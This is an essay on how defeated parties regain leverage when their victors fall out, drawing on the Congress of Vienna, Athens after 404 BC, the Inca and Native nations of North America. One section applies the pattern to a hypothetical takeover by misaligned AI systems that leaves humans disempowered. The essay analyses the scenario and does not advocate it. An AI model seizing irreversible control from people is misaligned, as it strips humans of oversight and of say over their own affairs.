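# How the losers of a war regain leverage when the victors fall out, and whether humans defeated by AI systems could do the same

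## The pattern and the words needed to discuss it

In the spring of 1814 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia defeated France and forced Napoleon to abdicate. On 3 January 1815, while the Congress of Vienna was still negotiating the peace, Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive treaty with France against Prussia and Russia. The French foreign minister, Talleyrand, had proposed it because, according to King's Collections' *The Congress of Vienna*, he saw a chance to win France a seat among the great powers.

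The same sequence turns up after other wars. Several states or groups combine against a common enemy and beat it. With the enemy gone, they have less reason to put up with one another, and they quarrel. One of them then asks the side they have just beaten for help against a former ally. The defeated side, which had to accept the winners' terms, can now ask for something in return.

The *defeated party*, or loser for short, is the state, people or group that lost the war and no longer sets the terms of the peace. The *victors' coalition* is the states or groups that won together, whether or not a treaty binds them. A *split* is a quarrel among the victors serious enough that each looks for support against the other. Most quarrels between allies never become that serious. A *swing partner* is a party whose choice of side could decide the quarrel, so the rivals offer it something. France was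 a defeated party in the spring of 1814 and a swing partner by January 1815.

*Victims of Success?*, a report Davis wrote on a NATO research fellowship, gives the two usual reasons why victors split. They fall out over the spoils because each fears that the others will gain more, and once the main threat has gone, each becomes the most likely threat to the rest. In *From Balance to Concert*, the political scientist Jervis (1985) argues that harshness toward the loser is unwise when today's enemy may be tomorrow's ally. He adds that because each victor also suspects its partners of planning a separate peace, the allies may compete to look reasonable to the loser.

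Davis lays out this reasoning in order to dispute it. He notes that the coalition of 1814 held together, and that France rejoined the great powers in 1818 through a treaty with all four victors, not as the ally of one faction. The treaty of January 1815 is evidence against his view, though it lasted only about five weeks. His objection matters for every later case because a defeated party can recover without any split among the victors. They may readmit it together if they think a contented former enemy is safer than a resentful one. A recovery after a war is therefore weak evidence for the pattern until someone shows that a quarrel among the winners produced it.

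### What the defeated party needs

The pattern helps the loser only if the victors are really split, one faction wants something the loser can supply, the loser is free to choose a side, and the loser can get something in return before that faction is able to abandon it.

Victors often stop short of a real split, and Jervis offers one reason. After a war against a state that came close to dominating all the others, the victors know that their old enemy will exploit any serious dispute among them, so they tone their disputes down to avoid fighting the same war again. The more the loser still frightens them, the more reason they have to stay on good terms. Jervis notes that this restraint is not absolute, since soon after the Napoleonic wars Britain was using France against Britain's former allies.

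A faction most obviously wants soldiers from the loser, but it may also want a harbour, territory between the rivals, factories, money, or a signature that makes a settlement look legitimate. It has to be willing to deal with the loser, though it need not like it. Jervis borrows the term "alliance handicaps" from the political scientist George Liska for the hatreds, ideologies and personal rivalries that keep states from allying with whoever would be most useful to them. A war against a would-be conqueror creates a large handicap, because the winners come to see the loser as aggressive by nature. Jervis's examples are France after Napoleon and Germany after each world war. Fear of the old enemy tends to fade over time, so if the victors split very early, each may refuse to deal with the loser even if it needs what the loser has.

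A loser's freedom to choose between the victors depends partly on its physical situation. If it has a victor's garrison in its capital, no army of its own and its leaders in custody, it cannot offer its support to anyone, or can offer it only to the victor occupying it. Its freedom also depends on which alliances it would accept. If everyone knows that it would never join one of the two factions, the other has little reason to make concessions for support that it expects to get anyway.

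Payment is the hardest of the four. A faction needs the loser's help only until the quarrel ends, so a promise to reward the loser after victory is weakest when it falls due. The loser wants a *credible commitment*, a promise it has reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible or would hurt the faction. It risks *abandonment*, being dropped by the faction it joined, usually when the victors make peace with each other.

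The obvious remedy is for the faction to deliver its side of the bargain first, but it has its own reason to resist. Weapons, territory and the withdrawal of occupying troops all make the loser stronger, and a stronger loser may turn on the faction that helped it. Britain and Austria had this worry in 1815, when neither was keen to see a French army back in central Europe. Recognition is easier to grant early, and much of what Talleyrand gained was recognition. Britain and Austria ended France's isolation by signing a treaty with it as an equal, and they could not easily undo that when the treaty lapsed.

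### When the loser can tip the balance

A party is *pivotal* when it is strong enough to change which side wins by joining one or the other. Suppose two victors have strengths *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger, and the loser has strength *c*. If allies' strengths add up and the stronger side wins, the loser is pivotal when *c* is greater than *a* − *b*.

If the loser stays out, *a* beats *b*. If the loser joins *a*, then *a* wins by a wider margin and the result is the same. Only by joining the weaker victor can the loser change anything, and it does so when *b* + *c* is greater than *a*. Rearranged, the condition is:

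*c* > *a* − *b*

The loser's leverage depends on the gap between the victors, not on how the loser compares with either of them alone.

Suppose two victors have strengths of 48 and 42 and the loser has 10. The loser has about a fifth of the stronger victor's strength, but it can decide the contest because its strength exceeds the gap of 6 between the victors. If it joins the weaker victor, their side wins by 52 to 48. If the loser had 5 instead, the weaker victor would lose by 48 to 47 even with its help, so the loser could not change the result.

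The loser's position can also change while its own strength stays the same. If the loser is again at 10 but the victors are at 55 and 35, the gap is 20, and the 10 that decided the first contest is no longer enough. If the victors were at 46 and 45, a loser at 2 would be enough. When the three grow at different speeds, whether the loser is pivotal can change from one year to the next, and a loser that grows more slowly than the gap between the victors will eventually stop being pivotal.

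The two victors want different things from a pivotal loser. In the first example, the weaker victor needs the loser to fight, while the stronger one needs it only to stay neutral, since 48 beats 42 without help. Neutrality is easier to provide than an army, and a loser that nobody would trust with weapons may still be able to trade its neutrality for concessions.

The stronger victor can also choose *pre-emption*, which means destroying, occupying or dividing the defeated party so that no rival can recruit it. If the loser and a rival together could outmatch the stronger victor, that victor has a reason to court the loser and also a reason to remove it. Its choice depends on the drawbacks of each course and on whether the rival could step in before the loser was removed. A loser that is about to become pivotal and has no protector yet is in more danger than one that will never be pivotal.

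The test leaves a good deal out. First, nobody knows the three numbers. In February 1815 Talleyrand heard that the Duke of Wellington had told the Russian tsar that the French army was as good as ever for a foreign war but probably worthless in a domestic political crisis. Napoleon landed in France on 1 March and the army went over to him, so the strength that Britain and Austria had contracted for in January soon belonged to their enemy.

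Uncertainty can also help a weak loser. If the weaker victor in the second example suspects that its rival's strength is 46 rather than 48, a loser of strength 5 might change the outcome after all, and a cautious leader will offer something for that chance. In practice, strengths don't simply add up. An army that has to cross hostile country to reach the fighting, or whose new allies keep it under guard, adds less than its full strength.

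The formula's other large omission is the possibility that the victors settle. War would harm both of them, and once they see that the loser would decide the outcome, the stronger has a reason to avoid war by conceding something to the weaker. The loser has then changed the bargain between its conquerors but gained nothing from it, unless it secured concessions beforehand. It may do no better if the victors fight. Suppose that the 42 and the 10 go to war together and destroy the 48. The 42 is then a victor facing a loser of 10, and it can keep or break the promises it made before the war. Passing the test gives the defeated party leverage, but whether it gains anything depends on the commitment problem, which the formula leaves out.

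### Surviving, regaining standing, and profiting

People who say that a defeated party "came back" may have any of three outcomes in mind, and these can come apart.

Sometimes a quarrel among the victors only lets the loser survive. Saxony's king had been Napoleon's ally, and in 1814 Prussia claimed his whole kingdom. German History in Documents and Images' *The Congress (1815)* names Austria as the chief objector, on grounds of its own security. Saxony came out of the Congress much smaller, with its king still on the throne. It survived because the victors disagreed over its fate, though none of them was seeking its help.

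France regained standing, which is more than leverage. By 1818 it was a full member of the great powers' conferences and had a say in arrangements that the victors had once made without it. A loser can regain standing without reversing the outcome of the war. France got back none of Napoleon's conquests, and its recovery is still the example people cite first.

Sometimes only some of the loser's leaders benefit. A faction that needs help often gives up less by rewarding a few people than a whole population, and offices, estates and pensions are easy to grant and withdraw. The people who accept them may go on speaking for the defeated party, so outsiders can mistake their gains for everyone's. Even when a country does recover, it can be hard to separate its leaders' gains from those of its population. With the Saxon question nearly settled, Talleyrand worked to restore a relative of his own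 king to the throne of Naples. That was a clear gain for the Bourbon family, but it is harder to say what it would have done for anyone else in France.

### Why people ask this about AI

The same pattern has been applied to a hypothetical *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse. The systems in such a scenario are usually *misaligned*, meaning that their goals conflict with those of the humans they are meant to serve. If several such systems with different goals took control together, they would be the victors' coalition and humans would be the defeated party. If the systems then came into conflict, would one of them need human help enough to offer something in return, and would that give people a second chance?

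*Disempowered humans*, the defeated party in this version, are humanity after an AI takeover, alive but without control over major decisions. The question arises only for takeovers that people survive, because a takeover that killed everyone, the extreme form of pre-emption, would leave nobody for any faction to court.

Under the definition of a takeover, humans cannot reverse the loss of control. This is best read as a statement about what humans could do by their own efforts, so it does not rule out a second chance. France in the summer of 1814 could not have overturned the settlement by itself either, but two of the victors gave it an opening for reasons of their own.

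The parties in the test need not be states. The same condition applies if *a* and *b* are the strengths of two AI factions and *c* is whatever humans could still add to one of them. But it is unclear how large *c* would be. A French soldier in 1815 was worth roughly as much as a Prussian one, so even after its defeat France had the kind of strength the victors were competing in. Humans who had lost to AI systems might have nothing comparable, and the systems might be able to make more of whatever they needed.

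The three outcomes also apply to humans defeated by AI systems. People might survive because no faction gained by killing them, but have no more say than Saxony had at Vienna. Or a few might live very well because one system found them useful, while humanity as a whole remained as powerless as it was right after the takeover.

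## Before 1815: Athens recovers, the Inca and the Native nations of North America do not

In 404 BC Athens surrendered to Sparta after nearly three decades of war and a siege that starved its people. By 391 BC it had walls and warships again, and Spartan ambassadors had come to offer it peace. It recovered because the states that had beaten it fell out, and two of them, Thebes and Persia, wanted its help. The conquerors of the Inca nobility in Peru also began fighting one another in 1537, as did those of the Native nations of eastern North America in 1775, but both peoples came out with much less than Athens. All three had something to offer, so that alone does not explain the difference.

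### Athens, 404–391 BC

When the Athenians asked for terms, the victors met at Sparta to decide what to do with them. Xenophon (1918, the date of the English translation), an Athenian who lived through these events, reports in his history *Hellenika* that the Corinthians and Thebans led a group of allies who opposed any treaty and wanted to destroy the city. The politician Andocides (1941) said in *On the Peace with Sparta*, a speech of 391 BC, that the allies meant to sell the citizens as slaves and lay waste to the countryside.

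The Spartans refused, saying they would not enslave a Greek city that had served Greece so well in its greatest danger, meaning the Persian invasions. Athens had to pull down the walls of its harbour, Piraeus, and the Long Walls that joined the harbour to the city. It also had to hand over all but twelve of its warships, take back its exiles, and follow Sparta in war by land and sea.

Gratitude may not have been Sparta's only motive for sparing Athens. In a speech reported by Xenophon, Theramenes, who had negotiated the surrender, argues that Sparta could have kept up the famine a little longer and left nobody alive. He says it stopped because it wanted an Athens populous enough to be of service. Some modern historians think Sparta's main motive was distrust of Thebes, Athens' neighbour to the north. If they are right, rivalry among the victors saved Athens before any of them had sought its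 support, much as it later saved Saxony.

Athens was weak in 404 BC, but it still had its people, harbour, rowers and shipwrights, which were the hardest things to replace. Critias, the harshest of the thirty oligarchs who ruled the city with the backing of a Spartan garrison, called it the most populous of the Greek states, which was a problem for him because it meant more enemies. Conon, an Athenian admiral, had escaped the last battle of the war and later took a command in the Persian fleet. The city mostly lacked money, which anyone who wanted to hurt Sparta could supply.

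The victors began to fall out over Athens itself. The oligarchs executed many people and drove others into exile, and Thebes, which had just asked for the city's destruction, took the exiles in. Livius, an online encyclopedia of the ancient world, attributes the change to Theban suspicion of the Spartan occupation. Plutarch's life of the Spartan commander Lysander, in the Perseids translation, records Theban decrees that opened every house in Boeotia, the region around Thebes, to Athenian fugitives and fined anyone who failed to help a fugitive under arrest. The Thebans also gave arms and money to Thrasybulus, the democrat who set out from their city to overthrow the oligarchs.

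Sparta's leaders also disagreed. In the life that Perseids publishes, King Pausanias marches to Athens claiming to support the oligarchs, but actually aims to stop Lysander from regaining control of the city through his friends there. Pausanias reconciled the two Athenian parties, and democracy returned in 403 BC. The treaty still bound Athens to follow Sparta, but Sparta no longer had a garrison or client government there to enforce it.

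By 395 BC Sparta was at war in Asia with the Persian king, whose money had paid for its victory over Athens. A Persian governor, Tithraustes, sent an agent to Greece with gold worth fifty talents of silver to give to leading men in Thebes, Corinth and Argos if they would make war on Sparta. Xenophon insists that the Athenians took none of it and were eager for war anyway. The Theban leaders then provoked a border quarrel between two of their neighbours, Sparta used it as a pretext to attack Thebes, and the Thebans sent envoys to Athens.

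In Xenophon's version of their speech, the envoys first dealt with an awkward subject, the Theban proposal to destroy Athens. They said it came from one man who happened to have a seat in the allied assembly, and that Thebes itself had never voted for it. But when Sparta summoned its allies to attack the democrats in Piraeus, all of Thebes had voted to stay at home. The envoys argued that Athens owed Thebes its help because this refusal was the main reason Sparta was angry with Thebes. They added that even the Athenians who had backed the oligarchy had a grievance against Sparta, which had put them in power and then handed them over to the democrats.

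The envoys then said everyone knew the Athenians wanted their empire back, and the way to get it was to help the people Sparta had wronged. The number of Sparta's subjects should encourage them, because Athens had had the most enemies when it ruled the most people, and those enemies had shown themselves as soon as someone offered to lead them. The envoys listed Sparta's likely enemies. Argos had always been hostile, and Elis had lost land and cities. The Corinthians, Arcadians and Achaeans had borne the costs and dangers of the war against Athens without sharing in the rewards. The cities Athens used to rule now had two masters, a Spartan governor and a local junta of ten. Even the Persian king had got nothing for the money he gave Sparta. Finally, they argued that Sparta's power would be easier to destroy than the Athenian empire had been, because Athens had ruled people who had no navy,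 while the Spartans were a few men ruling a great many who were just as well armed.

The assembly voted unanimously to help. Thrasybulus told the envoys that Athens was repaying them with a greater favour than it had received. Thebes had only declined to march against Athens, and the Athenians were now going to fight beside the Thebans while Piraeus had no walls.

It is uncertain how much of this speech was given. Van Wijk (2021) notes in *Risky Business* that Xenophon was not there, that he records no opposing speaker or plan of campaign, and that some scholars think he invented the speech. Van Wijk thinks it preserves the gist of what was said. Andocides separately recalls the alliance, and part of the treaty survives as an inscription.

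The treaty was also more cautious than the speech. Athens agreed only to a defensive pact and did not declare war on Sparta. The inscription names the other party as the Boeotians rather than the Thebans, and van Wijk infers from this that Athens accepted Boeotian control of Oropos and Plataea, which had changed hands in the war. He finds it odd that the Athenians did not ask for more when Thebes was in such trouble. They may have expected to get the land later, once Boeotia had joined the new empire that the envoys described.

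Athens rebuilt its walls, though it never got that empire. In 394 BC a Persian fleet under Conon and the governor Pharnabazus defeated the Spartan navy. Conon then asked Pharnabazus to let him keep the ships, maintain them with contributions from the islands, and use them to help rebuild the Athenian walls. He said nothing could hurt the Spartans more, since it would undo what they had worked hardest to achieve. Pharnabazus agreed and gave him extra money. According to van Wijk, work on the Long Walls had already begun by 395, but Conon's crews now built a large part of the walls, and Persian money paid the carpenters and masons. Volunteers also came from Boeotia, whose delegates had once asked for the city's destruction.

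Sparta then tried to win Persia away from Athens, which Persia had been arming. The Spartan envoy Antalcidas offered the king the peace he had wanted, in which Sparta gave up any claim to the Greek cities of Asia. Tiribazus, the king's general, was delighted. He secretly gave Antalcidas money for a fleet and imprisoned Conon, the Athenian admiral. Within a few years, the king's next commander, Struthas, was supporting Athens again.

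The Athenians kept their walls through all of this, because only an enemy strong enough to take the city could have pulled them down. In 391 Andocides urged the assembly to accept a Spartan peace offer, comparing it item by item with the surrender of 404. The surrender had made Athens demolish its walls and limited it to twelve ships. The new terms let it rebuild the walls, have as many ships as it liked, and hold the islands of Lemnos, Imbros and Scyros. Andocides was defending a treaty he had helped to negotiate, and one modern scholar thinks the speech is a later fabrication, though others accept it. Even he did not claim that the empire would return. To recover the Chersonese (the Gallipoli peninsula), the colonies and Athenian property abroad, the city would need the help of its allies and Persia, and they had refused.

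The assembly turned the offer down. A few years later Persia fully changed sides, and its king dictated a general peace. Sinclair, in *The King's Peace and the Employment of Military and Naval Forces 387-378*, quotes the terms that Xenophon recorded. The king took the Greek cities of Asia and declared nearly all the others independent, but Athens kept Lemnos, Imbros and Scyros. Athens had lost Persia's support but remained a power. In 370 BC the Spartans needed Athenian help against Thebes, and Xenophon has them remind the Athenians that Thebes had wanted to destroy Athens and Sparta had prevented it.

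### Manco and Paullu Inca, 1537–1572

In early 1537 Manco Inca was in a stronger military position than Athens had been in 395 BC. Spaniards under Francisco Pizarro had seized the Inca empire, and in December 1533 Pizarro had installed Manco in Cuzco as a ruler under Spanish control. After the Spaniards robbed and humiliated him, Manco raised an army and besieged them in the city. Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, was away on an expedition to Chile with Manco's brother Paullu. Almagro believed the Spanish king's grants gave him Cuzco, and he returned to find an Inca army around the city and two of Pizarro's brothers inside it.

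He waited outside while the parties talked. Lamana (1997), in *Estructura y acontecimiento, identidad y dominación*, describes confused negotiations among Manco, Paullu, Almagro and Hernando Pizarro that changed nothing. The podcast episode *Almagro Returns* includes a letter in which Almagro calls Manco his son and brother and promises to return what the Spaniards had taken from him and punish those responsible. The presenter points out that Almagro exaggerated his army and his royal powers. A podcast is weak evidence for the wording of a letter from 1537, but such an offer would have suited Almagro, who needed to get the Pizarros out of Cuzco.

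Manco's son Titu Cusi Yupanqui (1992) composed an Inca account of these years, *Instrucción al licenciado don Lope García de Castro*, in 1570. In her introduction to the modern edition, the historian Liliana Regalado de Hurtado describes the talks as an attempt to form a common front against the Pizarros. She writes that they probably failed because Paullu intervened to stop his brother Manco from recovering his position in Cuzco. Almagro took the city in April 1537 and captured both Pizarro brothers. That year he gave Paullu the royal fringe that Inca rulers wore as a crown.

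The Spaniards had their own reason to be wary of Manco. Lamana explains that leading Indians against other Spaniards was among the most serious charges one conquistador could bring against another before the Crown. In 1537 Francisco Pizarro had witnesses in Lima questioned on whether Almagro had taken ten thousand Indian allies into battle and publicly urged them to fight Christians. This is an alliance handicap of the kind Jervis describes. Almagro used Paullu's men anyway, but an open pact with the Inca who had besieged Cuzco would have given his enemies a much better case against him.

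Hernando Pizarro defeated Almagro in April 1538 and executed him. Manco had already withdrawn to Vilcabamba, a forested mountain region north-west of Cuzco, where Spaniards kept approaching him to talk. Regalado de Hurtado lists a contact with Francisco Pizarro in 1539, though she hesitates to call it a negotiation because Manco answered Pizarro's demands for friendship with irony. That contact ended after Spaniards killed Manco's wife, Cura Ocllo. Talks through one of Pizarro's lieutenants in 1541 stopped when Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro, and later talks with the royal governor, Cristóbal Vaca de Castro, were cut short when the first viceroy arrived. The Cuzco town council also heard a rumour that Manco had agreed with Almagro's son to attack the city, but no attack came. Each approach depended on one Spaniard, and Almagro, Pizarro and Almagro's son all died violently between 1538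 and 1542.

Vaca de Castro ended this round of the Spanish civil wars by beating Almagro's son in September 1542. A handful of the losers fled to Vilcabamba, where Manco took them in. In 1545, by Regalado de Hurtado's dating, they stabbed him to death. Titu Cusi, then a boy, later spoke of about eighteen wounds and said he had escaped into the forest. The historian Edmundo Guillén thinks the killers conspired with the Pizarro party in Cuzco. Regalado de Hurtado finds such a pact between enemies hard to believe, and on the evidence she suspects violent tempers and arrogance more than a plan. If they did plan it, the motive is easy to see, since they needed a pardon from the winning side and had little else to offer for one.

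Paullu stayed close to whoever held Cuzco. He served Almagro until Almagro's defeat, then helped the Pizarros against his own brother, and later supported the Crown's governor. He became a Christian, took the name Cristóbal and received an *encomienda*, the right to the tribute and labour of several Indian communities. He died in Cuzco in 1549, still holding his rank. His grandson Melchor Carlos was still important enough to worry Spanish officials, who had heard people call him "Capac Inca", a royal title.

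Ella Temple, who wrote the first detailed studies of Paullu in 1939, saw him as a puppet. Lamana objects that this view comes from Spanish chroniclers who took sides between Almagro and Pizarro and described Paullu's crowning to suit their side. In his account, the Incas were still fighting over a disputed succession, and the Spaniards were one more part of that contest. The historian Sabine Mac Cormack notes that several early writers, including Agustín de Zárate, portrayed Paullu as a loyal ally of the Spaniards almost from the start, and that testimony collected at the request of his grandson Melchor Carlos supported this portrayal.

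Paullu may well have had aims of his own, but his people did not necessarily benefit from his position. He and his family received titles and tribute rights, while ordinary Andeans served in the Spanish factions' armies and kept paying tribute to the winners. Almagro's offer to Manco, as far as anyone can reconstruct it, also concerned one ruler's property, household and rank. Because two brothers claimed to be the Inca, a Spanish faction could choose the one who asked for less.

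Manco's successors kept an independent court in Vilcabamba, which Paullu never had, until a Spanish army took the place in 1572. The Spanish civil wars gave them time, but they got their best terms after those wars ended. In 1558 Manco's son Sayri Túpac left Vilcabamba with a small following, and the Spanish gave him control of the valuable Yucay valley near Cuzco, while the rest of the court stayed behind. Titu Cusi then negotiated for an estate worth 5,000 pesos a year and kept finding reasons not to leave. He could do this without a split among the Spanish, because his refuge was hard to attack and they wanted him out of it.

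### Native nations between Britain and the United States, 1763–1815

During the Seven Years' War, many of the nations of the Great Lakes and the Ohio country fought beside France. France lost, and in the peace of 1763 it gave up Canada and nearly all its claims east of the Mississippi to Britain. No Native nation took part in the talks, and several said that Britain had defeated only the French. That summer, warriors from many nations, led by the Ottawa leader Pontiac and others, captured eight British forts. In October, George III issued a proclamation that barred colonists from settling west of the Appalachians, which they resented. His ministers had already planned such a line, but the uprising made them act sooner.

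When the colonists rebelled in 1775, they first asked the Native nations to stay out of the war. Their governing body, the Continental Congress, told the Six Nations of the Iroquois that it was "a family quarrel." Before long both sides wanted Native warriors. The Mohawk leader Joseph Brant went to London and came back convinced that the king would settle his people's complaints about land if they fought for Britain. In 1779 Frederick Haldimand, the governor of Quebec, promised to restore the Mohawks to their prewar position once the war ended.

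The Americans appeared to offer more. In the treaty of Fort Pitt of September 1778, the United States guaranteed the land of the Delaware, a nation of the Ohio country, in return for warriors and free passage for American troops. The treaty also said that the Delaware and other friendly nations might form a state with a representative in Congress, but this required Congress's later approval, which it never gave. White Eyes, the Delaware leader who had favoured the alliance, died within weeks, and an American official later wrote that militiamen had murdered him. In March 1782 Pennsylvania militia killed ninety-six unarmed Christian Delawares at the mission village of Gnadenhutten.

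Britain's Native allies learned in 1783 that they could not rely on its promises. The treaty of Paris drew the new border through the Great Lakes and down the Mississippi, which put most of their land inside the United States. Its ten articles do not mention the Native nations. The British commander at Niagara reported that the Iroquois there could hardly believe it, because they were the king's allies, not his subjects, and he had no right to give away land that was not his. Haldimand tried to make amends in 1784 with a large tract on the Grand River, in what is now Ontario. This helped the Iroquois who were willing to move to Canada, but not the Shawnee or the Miami, who wanted to keep the land they lived on.

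Britain also kept its garrisons at Detroit, Niagara and other posts on the American side of the border, so the nations of the Ohio country still had a possible patron. They formed a confederacy, claimed the Ohio River as their boundary, and in November 1791 destroyed an American army under Arthur St. Clair, killing more than 600 soldiers. Their leverage was greatest in the next two years. In 1793 American commissioners offered to return part of the disputed land and pay well for the rest, and conceded that the United States had been wrong to claim that the peace of 1783 made it the owner of Native land. The confederacy refused the money and suggested that the government give it to the settlers so that they could move away.

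The confederacy might have been more willing to bargain if British officials had not encouraged it to expect support. In February 1794 Lord Dorchester, the governor of Canada, told a Native delegation that he would not be surprised to see Britain at war with the United States within the year. British troops then built a new post, Fort Miamis, on the Maumee River in what is now Ohio. On 20 August General Anthony Wayne defeated the confederacy's warriors a few miles away, at Fallen Timbers. They fell back to the fort but found its gates closed, because the commander, Major William Campbell, would not start a war with the United States on his own authority. He exchanged angry letters with Wayne but held his fire while Wayne's men burned the crops and storehouses nearby. In November Britain agreed in the Jay Treaty to hand over the posts by June 1796, and in 1795 the confederacy gave up most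 of present-day Ohio in the Treaty of Greenville.

The Shawnee leader Tecumseh had fought at Fallen Timbers, but he still allied with Britain in the War of 1812 and helped it capture Detroit. When the British general Henry Procter prepared to retreat in September 1813, Tecumseh reminded him of the closed gates, and of the earlier war in which the king had made friends with the Americans "without our knowledge". He said he was afraid it would happen again. He died in battle less than three weeks later.

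At first Britain seemed likely to treat his people better this time. When peace talks opened at Ghent in August 1814, its negotiators made a Native buffer state a condition of any treaty. The border would have followed the Greenville line of 1795, and neither Britain nor the United States could have bought land inside it. The American delegates refused, objecting that about 100,000 of their citizens already lived there. Britain would have had to fight on for another year or more to get the buffer state. British taxpayers were tired of war, and the cabinet had the Congress of Vienna to deal with, so it dropped the demand within about two months.

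The negotiators replaced it with Article 9, in which the United States agreed to make peace with the Native nations it was fighting and to restore the possessions, rights and privileges they had enjoyed in 1811. The Greenville cession and several later ones predated 1811, so the article did not restore that land. It also included no means of enforcement. In August 1814 General Andrew Jackson had made the Creeks of the south-east, many of whom had fought on his side, give up more than 20 million acres. The Creeks' British supporters argued that Article 9 restored this land. The American government kept it, and Britain did not go to war again over it.

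### Why Athens did better

Some writers on AI takeover use the conquest of the Americas as a model. Technology does not fully explain why Athens recovered and the Incas and the Ohio nations did not. Athens fought with the same ships and spears as its enemies, while the Incas faced steel, horses and guns. Even so, Manco kept the Spaniards under siege in Cuzco for most of a year, and his men learned to use captured horses and weapons. The warriors who beat St. Clair had muskets much like those of his soldiers, but they could not make guns or powder and had to get them from the British. This dependence hurt the Ohio nations most after Britain made peace, because Britain no longer needed them and could stop the supplies.

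Population changed more slowly. Athens had lost many people to plague, war and famine, but none of its rivals was growing fast enough to make it irrelevant. Epidemics had reached the Andes by the time of the conquest and probably killed well over half the population within fifty years. But in 1537 the Incas still vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, so population loss can't be why Manco's talks failed. In North America, population growth among the victors mattered a great deal. The United States had 3.9 million people in 1790 and 7.2 million in 1810, and Ohio alone went from about 45,000 settlers to about 230,000 between 1800 and 1810. The Ohio confederacy destroyed the main American army in 1791. Twenty years later it could not have tipped the balance even with as many warriors, because the gap it had to fill had grown so much.

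The losers also differed in whether they could choose a side. Thebes and Persia both wanted Athens as an ally, and Sparta eventually made offers too. Manco's brother Paullu was willing to take his place and ask for less. The nations of the Ohio country had no real choice, since the Americans wanted their land and Britain could count on their support without offering much in return. The Creeks had more room, because Spain held Florida and competed with the United States for their trade. Their leader Alexander McGillivray signed a treaty with Spain in 1784 and another with the United States in 1790, in which the Americans guaranteed Creek land that Georgia claimed. Secret articles in the second treaty made him an American brigadier general with a salary of $1,200 a year, and he went on taking a Spanish pension. The Creeks gained some protection for a time, and McGillivray, like Paullu, gained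 an income.

Athens also took part when others discussed its future. Its ambassadors argued with Antalcidas in front of Tiribazus, and its assembly had forty days to debate the Spartan terms of 391 BC. In Peru, by contrast, Almagro and Francisco Pizarro bargained over their own claims when they met at Mala in 1537, and their agreement broke down at once. No Native nation took part in the North American peace talks of 1763, 1783, 1794 or 1814. Each time, a European power gave up its allies' interests for something it wanted more. In 1783 Britain hoped for good relations and trade with its former colonies, and in 1794 it was at war with France and wanted the Americans to stay neutral. Prussia had abandoned Poland in much the same way a year or two earlier.

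A seat at the talks might not have saved these allies. States usually get one because the others worry about their armies, and a Shawnee delegate at Ghent could not have made the British cabinet fight another campaign. Athens had its own ambassadors and still could not stop Persia from siding with Sparta. But Persia had helped pay for Athens' walls several years earlier and could not take them back. The Ohio nations relied on a British fort, and a British officer decided whether to open it to them.

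## France at the Congress of Vienna, 1814–1818

Unlike the Ohio nations, France came out of its defeat in 1814 with an army and a country that did not depend on a patron. The first Peace of Paris, signed on 30 May, took away Napoleon's conquests and left France with roughly its borders of 1792. The treaty did not limit the French army or demand an indemnity, and it let France keep the art its soldiers had taken from the rest of Europe. The victors had let the Bourbon family return to the throne, and their troops went home, leaving the new king, Louis XVIII, to govern from his own capital.

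The victors granted these terms together because they wanted the restored monarchy to survive. France had not yet gained from any quarrel among them, but they had already failed to agree on how to divide the land they had taken. In early May the Prussian chancellor, Hardenberg, drew up a plan for the whole of central Europe, and Tsar Alexander I of Russia rejected it. Webster argues in *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815*, a history he wrote in 1918 for British officials about to negotiate another peace, that if the victors had agreed on the plan, they would have put it into a secret article that France would have had to sign. Talleyrand could then have done nothing at Vienna. Instead, the secret article bound France only to accept a settlement on principles "determined upon by the Allied Powers amongst themselves".

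Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia (the Four) meant to hold France to that. They wanted the Congress to approve what they had already decided, though much of the public expected a kind of parliament of Europe. In London in June, they agreed that each would keep at least 75,000 men ready for war until the settlement was complete. Their ministers met in Vienna in mid-September, before most other delegates had arrived, and on 22 September they signed a protocol reserving the territorial questions to themselves. They would tell France and Spain the results first and the rest of Europe afterwards. For the sake of appearances, a committee of the Four plus France and Spain would direct the Congress. The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, signed the protocol but thought its wording "rather repulsive against France" and added a declaration that the Four should treat France as a friendly power.

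### The quarrel over Poland and Saxony

In 1807 Napoleon had created a Polish state, the Duchy of Warsaw, from land he took from Prussia and later Austria. Russian troops now held it, and Alexander wanted to turn nearly all of it into a kingdom of Poland with himself as king. Prussia would then lose most of its old Polish provinces, and Russia had promised in 1813 to restore Prussia to its strength before Napoleon defeated it. Hardenberg therefore asked for all of Saxony as compensation.

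Austria stood to lose on both sides, with Russia at Cracow and Prussia at Dresden, close to its province of Bohemia. Castlereagh cared less about Saxony. He wanted a strong centre in Europe that could resist both France and Russia, and a Russian Poland reaching far to the west would weaken that centre.

The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, at first agreed, in October 1814, that Prussia could have all of Saxony if its chancellor, Hardenberg, joined Britain and Austria in opposing Tsar Alexander over Poland. The Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, accepted on 22 October, on condition that the opposition succeeded. The three ministers planned to confront Alexander during a royal visit to Buda, but Alexander acted first. He denounced Metternich and Hardenberg in front of their own monarchs, and Frederick William III of Prussia, who was devoted to him, gave way at once.

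The Four were now split two against two. Prussia relied on Russia to get it Saxony, and in November the Russian commander there handed Saxony over to Prussian administration. Austria and Britain withdrew their offer because Prussia had not met its terms. On 10 December Metternich proposed giving Prussia only part of Saxony, with about 400,000 people. Hardenberg was so angry that he showed the tsar Metternich's confidential letters, and Alexander tried to get Metternich dismissed. All the great powers began military preparations.

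A defeated power might matter in this contest. Britain had money and a navy but few soldiers on the continent, and Austria would have had to face Russia and Prussia on land almost alone. France had the only other large army in Europe.

### Talleyrand's method

Talleyrand had been looking for an opening since the summer. He had told Castlereagh that France and Britain should act together at Vienna as the only two disinterested powers, and Castlereagh stopped in Paris on his way there for two long talks with him and the king. Castlereagh was cordial, but he would discuss cooperation only on condition that the alliance of the Four remained intact.

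Talleyrand reached Vienna on the evening of 23 September, and a week later the Four invited him and the Spanish delegate to hear what they had decided. He objected to the word "Allies" in their paper and asked whom they were allied against, since France was now at peace with all of them. He also denied that the Four, or the Six, had any right to direct the Congress. The Peace of Paris had called the Congress, he argued, so any preparatory committee should consist of the eight states that had signed that peace, with the approval of the full Congress. The Four dropped their committee of six and accepted the eight. This was a formal victory for Talleyrand, but the Four kept settling Poland and Saxony without him, in private letters and conversations.

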